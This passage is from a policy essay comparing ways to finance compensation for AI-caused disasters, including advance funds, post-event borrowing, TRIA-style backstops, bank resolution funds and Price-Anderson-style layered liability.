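If the fee depended on an estimate of the risk, a wrong estimate could do a lot of damage. Suppose the true chance of a $50 billion disaster is 1%, but the survey estimate is 0.1%. The fee would be $50 million instead of $500 million. Precautions that halved the risk would save the developer only $25 million in fees, so it would not spend $100 million on them. If the estimate were 10%, the fee would be $5 billion, and the developer might abandon a useful model or train it in another country.

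This objection is strong against relying on risk-based fees alone, but weaker against a flat levy on revenue, which could fill a fund even if nobody agreed on the risk. A government could raise most of the money through the flat levy and keep adjustments for risk small until it had better evidence. Developers would have less reason to be careful, but mistakes in estimating the risk would do less harm.

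A fund that has paid nothing for ten years is also an obvious target for politicians who need money for schools or tax cuts. The law could require a supermajority vote to use the fund for anything else, and it could set no expiry date for the levy. Trout instead wants an expiry date or a gradual handover to private payers, so that the program does not outlive its usefulness. That makes sense for a program that spends its fees each year, but the history of the oil taxes suggests that a fund that needs decades to fill would be safer with regular reviews than with automatic expiry.

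A fund of any realistic size would also be too small for the worst disasters. Even $50 billion would pay only 5% of a $1 trillion loss. The fund could pay more by borrowing against later payments, as California's can. At an interest rate of 4%, the $15 billion a year from a 10% levy would cover the interest on $375 billion of debt, but none of the principal. But if the disaster led governments to shut down the most capable models, developers would lose much of the revenue they need to pay the levy, and taxpayers would owe the rest of the debt.

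## The case for paying after the event

A fund built up in advance could be far too small for the disaster that happens, or it could sit unused for decades. A government that waits avoids both problems because it raises the money once it knows how much damage was done and who suffered it.

Until a disaster happens, the money in the fund could be used elsewhere. Suppose the fund's bonds pay 4% a year, while repairing bridges and power lines would have returned 7%. Keeping $50 billion in the fund would then cost the country $1.5 billion a year. Over 30 years that comes to $45 billion, almost as much as the disaster would cost.

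A solvent government can also borrow quickly. When the pandemic closed much of the economy in the spring of 2020, the US Treasury borrowed about $2.75 trillion in three months, and the interest rate on its ten-year bonds stayed below 1%. At that pace, it could raise $50 billion in two days.

Borrowing lets the government collect the taxes slowly. In 1979, the economist Robert Barro argued that governments should borrow in emergencies to avoid sudden jumps in tax rates. Economists often assume that the harm a tax does to the economy grows with the square of its rate. If so, a tax one-tenth as high does one-hundredth of the harm each year, so repaying the debt over ten years does a tenth of the harm of raising all the money in one year. The same reasoning would favor collecting the tax before the disaster if anyone knew when it was coming.

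A standing fund may also encourage claims. If a public fund will pay, a developer has little reason to fight a doubtful lawsuit, and the claimants' lawyers know how much money the fund holds. Politicians may also spend the money on something else before a disaster happens. A government that keeps no such fund avoids both problems.

But this argument applies only to a government that investors still trust after the disaster. In September 2008, Ireland guaranteed the debts of its banks with no money set aside. The rescue eventually cost about €64 billion, in a country of about 4.5 million people. By November 2010 the government could no longer borrow at an affordable interest rate and had to accept €67.5 billion in emergency loans from other European countries and the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

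### What Congress paid after September 11, 2001

The terrorist attacks of September 11 killed nearly 3,000 people and exposed American Airlines and United Airlines, whose planes the hijackers had used, to lawsuits far larger than their insurance. Eleven days later, President George W. Bush signed a law with four main parts:

- up to $5 billion in grants to airlines, for the days when the government had grounded their planes and for the passengers they lost afterwards;
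- up to $10 billion in loan guarantees, under which the government would repay an airline's lenders if the airline could not;
- a limit on the airlines' liability for the attacks, set at the amount of their liability insurance, which was about $1.5 billion for each of the four planes;
- a fund for injured people and the families of the dead, with no fixed limit on what it could spend.

People who applied to the victims' fund had to give up their right to sue the airlines. The fund had paid about $7 billion of public money when it finished in 2004. About $6 billion went to the families of 2,880 people who died, an average of roughly $2.1 million per death, and about $1 billion went to 2,680 injured people. About 97% of eligible families chose the fund over suing.

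The money did not cover people who fell ill years later from the dust at the World Trade Center. Congress reopened the fund for them in 2011 with a fixed budget of about $2.8 billion and added $4.6 billion in 2015. This was still too little, and in February 2019 the fund announced it would cut new awards by half or more. Congress removed the spending limit that summer.

These payments are good evidence that a government can compensate thousands of victims without having saved for it. They also show that the companies involved may not have to pay, since Congress did not charge the airlines for the victims' fund. If Congress did the same after an AI disaster and capped the developer's liability at its $300 million of insurance, the developer would owe 0.6% of the $50 billion test loss.

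### A promise without a fund

Before the September 11 attacks, American insurers normally covered terrorism in ordinary business policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them about $60 billion in today's money, and many then stopped covering terrorism, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026). Lenders often refuse to finance a building without insurance, so Congress feared that construction and other investment would suffer.

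Congress passed TRIA in November 2002. The act created a backstop, a government promise to pay losses above what private payers must cover. There is no fund behind the promise. The government finds the money after an attack and then gets some or all of it back through a surcharge on insurance policies, which is called recoupment. The rules in 2026 are:

1. Insurers must offer terrorism cover to businesses that buy the main kinds of property and liability insurance. The businesses can decline it.
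2. After an attack, the Treasury secretary decides whether to certify it as terrorism. It must have caused more than $5 million in insured losses.
3. The government pays nothing unless certified attacks cause more than $200 million in insured losses that year.
4. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of the premiums it earned the year before on the kinds of insurance that TRIA covers.
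5. Above the deductible, the government pays 80% of the insurer's losses and the insurer pays 20%.
6. Insurers and the government together pay at most $100 billion a year, according to the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). An insurer that has paid its deductible owes nothing for losses above this cap.

To determine how much it must recoup, the Treasury sets an amount that private payers should bear in the end. Its *IMARA Calculation for Calendar Year 2026 Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2025) puts this at $58.7 billion, or the whole insured loss if that is smaller. If insurers have paid less, the law requires the Treasury to collect 140% of the difference. It may also recover the rest of what it paid, but a surcharge for this purpose cannot exceed 3% of premiums.

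### Who would pay for one attack

Suppose an attack in 2026 causes $50 billion of insured losses, split equally among ten insurers that each earned $10 billion in eligible premiums the year before. Each insurer owes its customers $5 billion. It pays the first $2 billion as its deductible. The government pays 80% of the remaining $3 billion, which is $2.4 billion, and the insurer pays the other $600 million.

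The ten insurers pay $26 billion in total and the Treasury pays $24 billion. Because the total loss is below $58.7 billion, the Treasury must recover its full $24 billion, and it collects 140% of that amount, or $33.6 billion. It ends up $9.6 billion ahead, before interest on what it borrowed.

The same ten insurers would share the other two test losses like this, if every dollar were an insured terrorism loss:

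| | $2 billion | $50 billion | $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers pay | $2 billion | $26 billion | $36 billion |
| The Treasury pays at first | $0 | $24 billion | $64 billion |
| Losses above the cap, which the program does not pay | $0 | $0 | $900 billion |
| Later policyholders must pay the Treasury | $0 | $33.6 billion | $31.7 billion |
| The Treasury may also recover | $0 | $0 | $41.3 billion |

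After the $50 billion attack, the Treasury would have to finish collecting by 2029. Eligible premiums were $319 billion in 2024, so the surcharge would be about 3.5% a year for three years. A bakery that paid $100,000 a year for its business insurance would owe about $3,500 more each year, even if it was a thousand miles from the attack and had declined terrorism cover.

TRIA would do little after most AI disasters. It would not apply to the faulty software update in the $50 billion case, which is not terrorism. A terrorist group might release the pathogen in the $1 trillion case, but TRIA does not cover life or health insurance, and many business policies exclude biological attacks.

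The Congressional Research Service notes that the act also largely does not address cyberterrorism, although the Treasury said in 2016 that cyber liability policies could qualify. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) told the Treasury in a public comment that the program does not suit cyber risk and that Congress should create a separate one with its own trigger, cap and recoupment. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop for correlated AI losses too.

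A surcharge like the one in the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) would be a poor choice for AI. Congress spread the cost over all business policyholders partly because it could not bill terrorists, but it could bill AI developers. If unrelated businesses paid instead, developers would have no more reason to be careful than before.

### What the promise has achieved

Terrorism insurance became widely available after 2002, and between 60% and 80% of businesses now have it, depending on the measure. No attack has led to a payment under TRIA, so the program has cost taxpayers almost nothing, as insurers often point out. But this also means that its process for paying claims and recouping the money has never been used. Insurers collected an estimated $68.3 billion in terrorism premiums between 2003 and 2023 and paid the government no premium for its promise to share their losses.

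A backstop promised beforehand can also limit the damage from an attack. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it caused a recession and insurers withdrew their cover, as they did in 2001. Borrowing after the disaster would pay the victims but would not by itself keep insurers in the market, while a backstop already in force might do both.

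Congress meant TRIA to last three years and has extended it four times. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that each renewal through 2015 reduced what the government might have to pay. For example, insurers' deductible rose from 7% of premiums in 2003 to 20% by 2020. GAO also expects serious disruption in the insurance market if the program ends.

The program's 12-day lapse at the start of 2015 was a small trial of this. According to the Office of Senator Crapo's *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*, insurers had already filed terrorism exclusions with state regulators, and these took effect automatically. Many businesses lost their cover without notice.

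The program now expires at the end of 2027. The House voted 373 to 15 on June 29, 2026, to extend it (*US House Passes Bill to Reauthorize Terrorism Risk Insurance Program*, 2026). The Senate passed its own bill on September 28 without a recorded vote (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). Both bills would add seven years, but they differ on some thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). The House version would raise the minimum loss for certification to $10 million in 2029. The two chambers had announced no agreement by early December.

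Some House members wanted the private sector to bear more of the losses. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited* describes a committee amendment that would have shortened the extension to five years and raised the trigger from $200 million to $250 million. The main disagreement is over whether two decades of government support have given insurers time to build a private market or removed their reason to build one.

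### Two ways to pay for failed banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, American and European lawmakers both wanted the financial industry, not taxpayers, to pay when a large bank fails, but they made opposite choices about whether to collect the money before or after a failure.

The US Orderly Liquidation Fund, which Congress created in 2010, is empty until a large financial company fails. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the agency that closes failed banks, can then take over the company and borrow from the Treasury to wind it down. The European Union's Single Resolution Fund, by contrast, collected money from euro-area banks for eight years, until it reached its target of 1% of insured deposits at the end of 2023.

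| | Orderly Liquidation Fund | Single Resolution Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Money held before a failure | None | About €80 billion |
| Who loses first | Shareholders, then creditors | Shareholders and creditors, usually up to at least 8% of the bank's liabilities and capital |
| How much it can provide | 10% of the company's assets at first, then up to 90% of the value of the assets available for repayment | Usually up to 5% of the bank's liabilities and capital |
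| Who pays in the end | The failed company's assets, then charges on large financial companies | Banks, through past contributions and extra charges if needed |

Congress considered filling the American fund in advance. The House passed a bill with a $150 billion fund, and an early Senate bill had one of $50 billion. Opponents called the money a bailout fund that would encourage banks and their lenders to expect a rescue. Lawmakers dropped the advance funding, so a failing company's competitors may have to pay afterwards.

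The European approach spares the surviving banks a large bill in the middle of a crisis, because even the bank that fails has already paid in. That could matter even more for AI. Suppose five developers each have revenue of $30 billion a year, one causes a $50 billion disaster and goes bankrupt, and the government borrows the money at 4% for ten years and charges the repayments to the other four. They would owe $6.2 billion a year, about 5% of their combined revenue. If frightened customers or new restrictions halved that revenue, the repayments would take about 10% of it, and another developer might fail.

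The best reply to this objection is to delay the bill. When Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, the FDIC protected all their depositors, including those with balances above the insurance limit. It used a deposit insurance fund that banks had already paid into, then charged about 114 banking organizations for the extra protection, whose cost it estimated at $16.3 billion in November 2023. The first payments were due more than a year after the failures, and most small banks paid nothing.

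Paying after the event works less well in an industry with five main companies than in one with thousands. Neither bank fund has had to pay for the collapse of a giant bank, so the comparison is based mostly on their design. Europe's strict rules about who bears losses first did work when Banco Popular failed in 2017. Its shareholders and junior bondholders lost everything, Santander bought the bank for €1, and the fund paid nothing.

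### The Samaritan's dilemma

The main objection to paying afterwards is that the prospect of aid may make a disaster more likely. The economist James Buchanan described the general problem in 1975 and called it the Samaritan's dilemma, after the biblical traveler who helped an injured stranger. Someone who is known to help people in trouble may encourage them to take less care to stay out of it. Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

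1. After a disaster, refusing to help would leave victims without money and might close services that the economy needs. The government would find this worse than paying.
2. It will therefore pay, whatever it said beforehand.
3. Developers expect this, and they also expect the payment to relieve them of part of what they would otherwise lose.
4. They spend less on reserves and precautions, because these would partly protect the government instead of their shareholders.
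5. Disasters become more likely, and more of the cost falls on taxpayers.

Trout accepts the first two steps. In Trout's view, a government cannot credibly promise to refuse help to victims or a critical industry, so it already insures them without being paid and should at least charge for doing so.

A simple calculation shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose a developer worth $400 billion to its shareholders has a 1% chance each year of causing a $50 billion loss. Most of its value is in future business, and it could not raise $50 billion after an accident. If it keeps $50 billion in a trust, it survives and its shareholders lose $50 billion. Without the trust it goes bankrupt and they lose everything, unless the government pays the victims and leaves the shareholders alone. If q is the chance of such a rescue, the trust saves the shareholders, in an average year:

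1% × [(1 − q) × $400 billion − $50 billion]

With no chance of a rescue, this is $3.5 billion, more than the $2.25 billion a year that the trust costs on the earlier assumptions, so the company should set up the trust. But once its shareholders think the chance of a rescue is above 31%, the trust is no longer worth its cost to them, even if the government has promised them nothing.

Economists call it charity hazard when people buy too little insurance because they expect disaster aid. In a 2018 paper on American flood insurance, Carolyn Kousky, Erwann Michel-Kerjan and Paul Raschky found that households bought less cover after their area received federal disaster grants, although they did not drop their policies altogether. AI companies are not much like homeowners, though, so they may respond differently.

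Big banks are a closer comparison. Before and after the 2008 crisis, lenders charged them less because they expected governments to rescue them. The IMF estimated in 2014 that this implicit guarantee was worth up to $70 billion a year to the largest American banks in 2011 and 2012. Such estimates vary widely, because researchers have to guess what lenders would have charged without the guarantee.

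### Would Washington really refuse?

American officials say they would not protect AI companies. Bessent has opposed a liability exemption, and Sacks wrote in November 2025 that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He argued that if one of the major developers failed, others would take its place. At about the same time, OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company did not want government guarantees for its data centers and should fail if it made mistakes it could not fix.

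Altman also told the economist Tyler Cowen that he expected the government to become the "insurer of last resort" for AI. He later explained that he meant catastrophes such as a large cyberattack on critical infrastructure, not the rescue of a company. The two statements are consistent, because a government can compensate a developer's victims and still let the developer go bankrupt.

Sacks's promise is believable if one developer fails for reasons specific to it. After September 11, the government offered airlines up to $10 billion in loan guarantees, but the board in charge approved only about $1.6 billion. In December 2002 it turned down United, one of the largest airlines, which filed for bankruptcy within days. United's planes kept flying, and its shareholders eventually lost everything.

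The promise is much harder to believe if the same fault affects several developers, because then nobody is ready to take their place. It will also become harder to keep as hospitals, banks and government agencies come to depend on a few models. Anthropic has committed to spend $900.9 billion on computing, so its suppliers, which include some of the largest companies in the country, have an interest in its survival. If it collapsed, they could ask Washington to keep it running.

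A government's denial that it would pay is weak evidence of what it would do after a catastrophe. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that bought and guaranteed much of America's mortgage debt, had to tell investors that the government did not guarantee their securities. Investors still lent to them at low interest rates. In September 2008 the government took over both companies, and it eventually put about $190 billion into them.

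Lenders do not seem to expect the same treatment for AI companies yet. Anthropic's junior debt yields about 8.5%, which is high for a borrower that the government is sure to rescue. But holders of junior debt might lose money even in a rescue, so the yield is weaker evidence of what other lenders expect.

### Making shareholders and survivors pay

Defenders of paying afterwards reply that aid encourages carelessness only if the company keeps the benefit. The government could pay the victims and then take the money back from the developer, or take the developer's shares. In September 2008, the Federal Reserve lent the insurer AIG up to $85 billion, and the government took a 79.9% stake in return. If shareholders lose everything whenever the government steps in, q in the formula above is zero for them, and the trust is again worth its cost.

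Taking the shares does stop aid from making the developer more careless, but a developer worth $400 billion would still be judgment-proof against a $1 trillion disaster.

Recoupment gives a weaker incentive if the whole industry shares the bill. A developer with a quarter of the industry's revenue would pay only $12.5 billion toward a $50 billion loss that it caused alone. Precautions that halved a 1% annual chance of the disaster would save it an average of $62.5 million a year, so it would not spend $100 million a year on them, although it would if it had to repay the government alone. Nuclear operators solve part of this problem by agreeing in advance to pay for one another's accidents, which gives them a reason to watch one another.

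A government can't recover its money from the responsible developer if the developer has no assets left, or from the surviving companies if the disaster has destroyed demand for their products. It may also decide not to collect. The federal flood insurance program borrowed from the Treasury to pay claims after Hurricane Katrina and later storms, and was supposed to repay the loans from premiums. In October 2017, after another series of hurricanes, Congress canceled $16 billion of the debt.

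Congress could make it harder to excuse AI developers from repayment later by setting the terms now. A law could require any developer whose victims receive federal aid to hand over shares worth the same amount, and require the Treasury to recover any shortfall from the industry over a fixed period. A later Congress could repeal the law, and would probably be most tempted to do so if the developer was also running software that hospitals and the army needed at the time.

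## The case for dividing the loss into layers

A large developer can pay for a $2 billion accident, but only a government could pay for much of a $1 trillion one. Supporters of layering want the law to fix in advance who pays which part of a loss, and in what order. The developer responsible and its insurer would pay first, because that developer controls the model. The other developers would pay next, because together they have more money than any one of them and understand the technology well enough to spot a careless competitor. The government would pay last, because it can borrow the money and spread the cost over everyone.

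Limiting the size of each layer also makes it easier to find someone to take it on. An insurer that would refuse to cover a developer's unlimited liability may agree to pay the first $500 million of a loss, because it knows the most it can lose.

The usual model for these proposals is the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on paying for nuclear accidents. CSIS reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has called on governments to make AI companies buy liability insurance under a similar law.

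### How the Price-Anderson Act works

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in September 1957, three months before the first full-scale American power reactor started up. Utilities would not invest in reactors while one accident could ruin them, and insurers would cover only $60 million. Congress promised to pay the next $500 million and capped liability at the combined $560 million. Between 1975 and 1982, it replaced the government's layer with payments from reactor owners.

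The current amounts are in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The commission (NRC) licenses American reactors. If an accident did $10 billion of damage to the public, the act would work like this:

1. The reactor's owner takes on the liability. Victims can still sue the maker of a faulty valve, but the owner's cover pays the damages. After a serious release of radiation, the owner also gives up most of its legal defenses, so victims do not have to prove negligence.
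2. Private insurance pays the first $500 million. Every reactor site must have this cover, which costs an average of $1.1 million a year for a site with one reactor.
3. The owners of all 95 reactors in the pool share the other $9.5 billion, which comes to $100 million per reactor. This payment is a retrospective premium, because owners owe it only after an accident. The most they can owe is about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total.
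4. If a court finds that the damage may exceed these two layers, the owners pay a surcharge of up to 5%. That would add about $750 million.
5. Above roughly $16.3 billion, nobody has promised to pay. Congress has undertaken only to decide whether more disaster relief is necessary.

The government no longer guarantees any fixed amount above the industry's layer. Trout and colleagues describe it as paying the third layer, and CSIS describes it as backing the first two, which was true under the 1957 act. Trout and colleagues also use an older figure, about $13 billion, for the second layer.

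A retrospective premium ties up very little money before an accident, whereas keeping $15 billion in a trust would, on the earlier assumptions, cost the owners $675 million a year. But the pool consists of promises to pay, so the money has to be collected after an accident. Reactor owners pay in annual instalments, according to the American Nuclear Society, and the current limit is about $25 million per reactor a year, so the $9.5 billion would take four years to collect unless Congress advanced it. Each owner must also show every year that it could pay an instalment, for example with a letter of credit.

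### What insurers paid after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted, although little radiation escaped. Insurers had $140 million of cover available. By the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area, insurance adjusters were ready to help. They advanced money for living expenses and asked people to return what they didn't spend, and people returned several thousand dollars. The insurers also replaced the lost wages of more than 600 people and families.

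They later settled a class action over residents' economic losses. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, claims and legal costs had totaled about $71 million. This was half of the first layer, so the owners of other reactors paid nothing.

Three Mile Island is good evidence that insurers can pay quickly when they have agreed beforehand who is responsible. The pool is untested, because no American accident has reached the second layer. It would also be too small for an accident like Fukushima in 2011. The plant's owner has paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation, roughly four times what the pool could provide.

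### How the nuclear industry polices itself

Most of the cost of Three Mile Island fell on the plant's owner, not on the public. Cleaning up the reactor cost about $1 billion, and the owner had $300 million of property insurance. The NRC now requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each site. The only company that provides it is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual that the utilities own.

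The utilities also set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within nine months of the accident. INPO inspects plants and shares what it learns with other operators. A utility must belong to INPO to insure with NEIL, as Trout explains, so a company that refused inspections could lose insurance it needs to operate.

INPO's influence was clearest at Philadelphia Electric. In 1987 the NRC shut the company's Peach Bottom plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO had warned the company about the plant for years. When INPO took its warnings to the board and the NRC, the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Trout cites this as a sign of INPO's power, but its private warnings had achieved little until the government closed the plant.

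Inspectors can also miss serious damage. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid, which neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed.

Shared liability may also have contributed little to this self-policing. Reactor owners had been liable for one another's accidents since 1977, at up to $5 million per reactor, but they founded INPO only after Three Mile Island had frightened the public and Congress. Trout attributes the success of self-regulation to pressure from other operators, a shared reputation, and the constant threat of government action. None of these depends on retrospective premiums, although larger premiums might have made the operators act sooner.

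### The layers proposed for AI

Trout and colleagues suggest four ways to pay for AI catastrophes: a developers' mutual, catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and a government backstop. The mutual would work much like NEIL, the US nuclear industry's mutual insurer. If an accident cost more than the responsible developer could pay, the liability rules could make the rest of the industry pay the remainder.

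In the coalition's sketch, as CSIS describes it, the developer or its insurer could pay roughly the first $500 million of losses. An industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars would pay next, followed by the government. Trout and colleagues call the proportions of their layers illustrative and leave the full design to a future paper.

Gregory Allen's CSIS paper supports the same order of payment but would delay the government's part. Congress would prepare the backstop now and authorize it only after a national database of AI incidents had produced enough loss data. Otherwise, Allen writes, it would be "a backstop authorized in the dark". He argues that the government should supplement the industry's money, not replace it, so that developers and insurers still lose money in an accident.

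Everyday errors are a poor guide to catastrophes, and a $50 billion accident could happen while Congress waited for more data. Congress did not wait for data before passing Price-Anderson, when the country had almost no experience of running power reactors. Allen's argument for waiting is stronger when applied to the size of the government's layer. Congress could create the first two layers without any public money and decide on the third later.

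Both proposals come from people with an interest in the result. The corresponding author of the coalition's report works for AIUC, which sells audits as well as AI insurance. According to Fortune (2025), one AIUC founder was an early Anthropic employee and another had been chief operating officer of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed AI auditors, paid for the CSIS paper, which recommends licensing them. One of the coalition report's authors works for Fathom, so the two reports are not fully independent.

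### The $50 billion loss in layers

Suppose the industry pool is $20 billion and five developers share it equally. The three test losses would divide like this:

| | $2 billion | $50 billion | $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The responsible developer or its insurer | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| The industry pool | $1.5 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Each developer's share of the pool | $0.3 billion | $4 billion | $4 billion |
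| The government | $0 | $29.5 billion | $979.5 billion |

The government would pay 59% of the $50 billion loss. It would pay 79% with a $10 billion pool and 39% with a $30 billion pool, so its share depends heavily on where the pool falls within the "low tens of billions". In a $1 trillion loss, the private layers would pay 2%, and the scheme would rely almost entirely on the government's promise to pay.

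Insurance for the first layer may be hard to buy. No developer is known to have $500 million of cover for these risks. At the 10% to 14% a year that Reti and Weil estimate for catastrophe bonds, that much cover would cost $50 million to $70 million a year, compared with about $1 million for a nuclear site. A rich developer could put $500 million in a trust instead.

Liability law is the larger obstacle. If a faulty update causes the $50 billion loss, the affected businesses' contracts limit the developer's liability to about $1 billion in total. The developer or its insurer would pay $500 million, the pool would pay another $500 million, and the businesses would bear the other $49 billion. The layers would help these businesses only if the law overrode their contracts after a catastrophe. This problem did not arise under Price-Anderson, because the people living near a reactor have not signed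 away their claims.

### Where the comparison with reactors fails

CSIS calls Price-Anderson a narrow instrument. It covers about a hundred reactors at known addresses, all licensed and inspected by one agency. An accident happens in one place, so everyone knows which reactor failed and roughly who might have been harmed. A fault in an AI model could appear at once in thousands of businesses across different industries and countries, with no common regulator. Some of those businesses might not know that a supplier's software used the model. CSIS concludes that an AI version would need new ways to certify an accident and divide the first layer of the loss among the companies involved.

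At Three Mile Island, adjusters could set up near the plant and wait for claimants to come in. After the faulty update, adjusters would have to work out, for each of 10,000 businesses, how much of its loss the model caused.

The nuclear comparison is stronger for the companies that would pay. A handful of developers build the leading models, so pooling them would be easier than pooling reactor owners. CSIS similarly notes that much of the risk originates with a few model developers, while the losses spread widely. A fund that billed developers could work even if its claims process were very different from the nuclear one.

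A fault shared by several developers would be harder to deal with. After a reactor accident, the owners of the other 94 reactors would probably still be able to pay. But if several developers used the same flawed safety method, they might all owe damages of their own just when they were supposed to pay for one another.

American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents because the Price-Anderson Act covers them. Insurers have begun excluding AI as well, but nothing has replaced the cover they are withdrawing.

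A national pool also leaves open what foreign victims would receive. Tran argues that AI harms will often cross borders and that rivalry between countries makes the cost hard to share. The nuclear precedent is discouraging. Countries adopted a convention on supplementary compensation for nuclear accidents in 1997, but it did not take effect until 2015. It would add about $57 million for an accident in the United States, or 0.1% of a $50 billion loss.

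### Five rivals in one pool

Equal shares are reasonable for reactors, since most large ones could do similar amounts of damage, but AI developers differ much more. If shares were proportional to revenue, a developer with half the industry's revenue would owe $10 billion of the $20 billion, even if its models were the safest. Shares based on risk would be fairer, but the members would have to agree on whose models were most dangerous.

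An AI pool might also need an exception for small developers, since a university lab that published a dangerous open-weight model could not pay $4 billion. Price-Anderson makes similar exceptions. It charges retrospective premiums only for reactors of at least 100 megawatts, and the government covers part of the liability of university reactors. But an AI lab's income does not limit the damage it could cause the way a reactor's size does. Foreign developers might also refuse to join the pool.

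A small pool also depends heavily on each member. The nuclear pool would lose about 1% of its money if the owner of one reactor went bankrupt, but the AI pool would lose 20% if one of its five developers did, unless the other four paid $5 billion each instead of $4 billion.

On the other hand, a small pool gives each member a strong reason to watch the others. Suppose one developer could halve its 1% annual chance of causing the $50 billion loss by spending $100 million a year on precautions. Of the $250 million a year that this would save on average:

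- the developer itself would save $20 million, through its share of the pool;
- the other four developers would save $80 million, or $20 million each;
- the insurer of the first layer would save $2.5 million;
- the government would save $147.5 million.

The developer would not take the precautions on its own. But the five developers together would save $100 million, just enough to cover the cost, so the other four have a reason to demand the precautions or help pay for them. In a pool of 95 equal members, each of the others would save only about $1 million a year, and most would probably leave the inspecting to someone else.

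It is uncertain whether AI developers would inspect each other. In 1979 most American utilities had a monopoly in their own region, so they could show other utilities how they ran their reactors without risking the loss of customers. AI developers compete for the same customers, and an inspector from a rival could learn how a new model works. Competition law may also prevent developers from agreeing on when to delay a release. An independent inspection body with its own staff, like the nuclear industry's INPO, could reduce both problems.

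Developers could also gain or lose from a rival's accident. Trout and colleagues expect an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island to hurt every frontier company, because the public already distrusts AI. That is plausible for a catastrophe, but after a smaller accident customers could move to a competitor, which might gain more in sales than it paid into the pool.

The members might also protect one another. INPO keeps its plant ratings confidential, which encourages operators to admit mistakes but prevents the public from judging them. Five AI companies that shared every large bill would all have reason to argue that no accident had met the legal definition and to lobby for a smaller pool. The NRC oversaw INPO's members and could close their plants, but American AI developers face no federal regulator with comparable powers, so a mutual might become mainly a way to share costs.

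### What the liability cap was worth

The main objection to Price-Anderson is that it subsidizes nuclear power. The subsidy is the difference between what a reactor's owner would pay for full insurance and what the owner pays for insurance up to the cap. According to the Congressional Research Service (2018), critics say the subsidy distorts energy markets, while supporters reply that victims get more certain and perhaps faster compensation than they would through ordinary lawsuits.

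Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, made the first formal estimate of this subsidy. They used the premiums insurers charged for the first $160 million of cover and the NRC's estimate of how likely the worst accident was to work out a probability for every size of loss in between.

The economist Anthony Heyes, with Catherine Liston-Heyes, later found that the study had misinterpreted how the insurance worked. Correcting this reduced the estimate by a factor of about ten (Heyes, Regulation, 2002). In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office instead used engineers' estimates of how often reactors would fail and how much harm the failures would do.

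| Estimate | Liability cap at the time | Subsidy per reactor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell, before 1982 | $560 million | $60 million |
| Dubin and Rothwell, after 1988 | $7 billion | $22 million |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes, correcting the 1988 figure | $7 billion | About $2 million |
| Congressional Budget Office, 2008 | About $10 billion | $600,000 |

Grist, an environmental news site, also reports a US Energy Information Administration estimate of about $30 million. That figure may not be independent of Dubin and Rothwell's, because Heyes knew of only two formal attempts to measure the subsidy, including his own.

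Part of the difference comes from the cap, because a higher cap makes the industry pay for more of each accident and so reduces the subsidy. But the estimates in the last three rows differ by a factor of 37 despite fairly similar caps, mainly because nobody knows how likely a very large accident is. Heyes wrote that his own estimate and the one it corrected were both unreliable. Both depend on somebody at an insurance company knowing the true risk and setting the premium accordingly, and in his view "no such person exists".

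The Congressional Budget Office also warned against treating its $600,000 figure as precise, and its published numbers do not fully account for it. The office expected a $500 billion accident three times in 100 million years, which averages only $15,000 a year. The rest must come from smaller accidents that it did not list, or one of the numbers is wrong.

The office also counted only the average loss, while a private insurer would charge for capital as well. If investors wanted 8% a year on the $490 billion needed to cover a $500 billion accident above the $10 billion cap, the cost would be nearly $400 million a year for each of about 100 reactors. This is only an illustration, since no insurer has ever offered such a policy, but it shows how much the size of the subsidy depends on whether it is measured by the average loss or the market price.

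Geoffrey Rothwell, who co-wrote the first estimate, later argued that the act provides no direct subsidy. According to *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, an article on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, he reasoned that without the act, a utility would buy what insurance it could and go bankrupt if the damage exceeded its value. Victims would then receive less than they would from the pool.

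For AI, the strength of Rothwell's argument depends on how rich the developer is. A start-up with $100 million could never pay for a $50 billion accident, so capping its liability at $20.5 billion would not reduce what its victims receive. Anthropic had about $211 billion after its share sale, not counting what it has spent since. Without a cap, it could owe the full $50 billion and might be able to pay. Under the layered scheme, it would pay $4 billion, or $4.5 billion if it also covered the first layer. A cap would therefore save the most money for the developers best able to pay.

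CSIS argues that if private insurance is sufficient, its proposed backstop would never pay out and would cost nothing. Heyes rejected the same argument about nuclear power. If the government paid for his car insurance, he wrote, he would be better off whether or not he crashed. A developer with free protection against its largest losses could likewise borrow more cheaply and take more risk, even in years without an accident.

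Congress may also find a subsidy hard to end. It expected Price-Anderson to last ten years, while the industry was young. In 2021 the NRC advised extending it by ten years rather than the usual twenty, partly because new kinds of reactor were on the way, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021). Congress instead extended it to the end of 2065. AI is changing faster than reactors, so a cap that suited developers in 2027 could be badly out of date by 2037.

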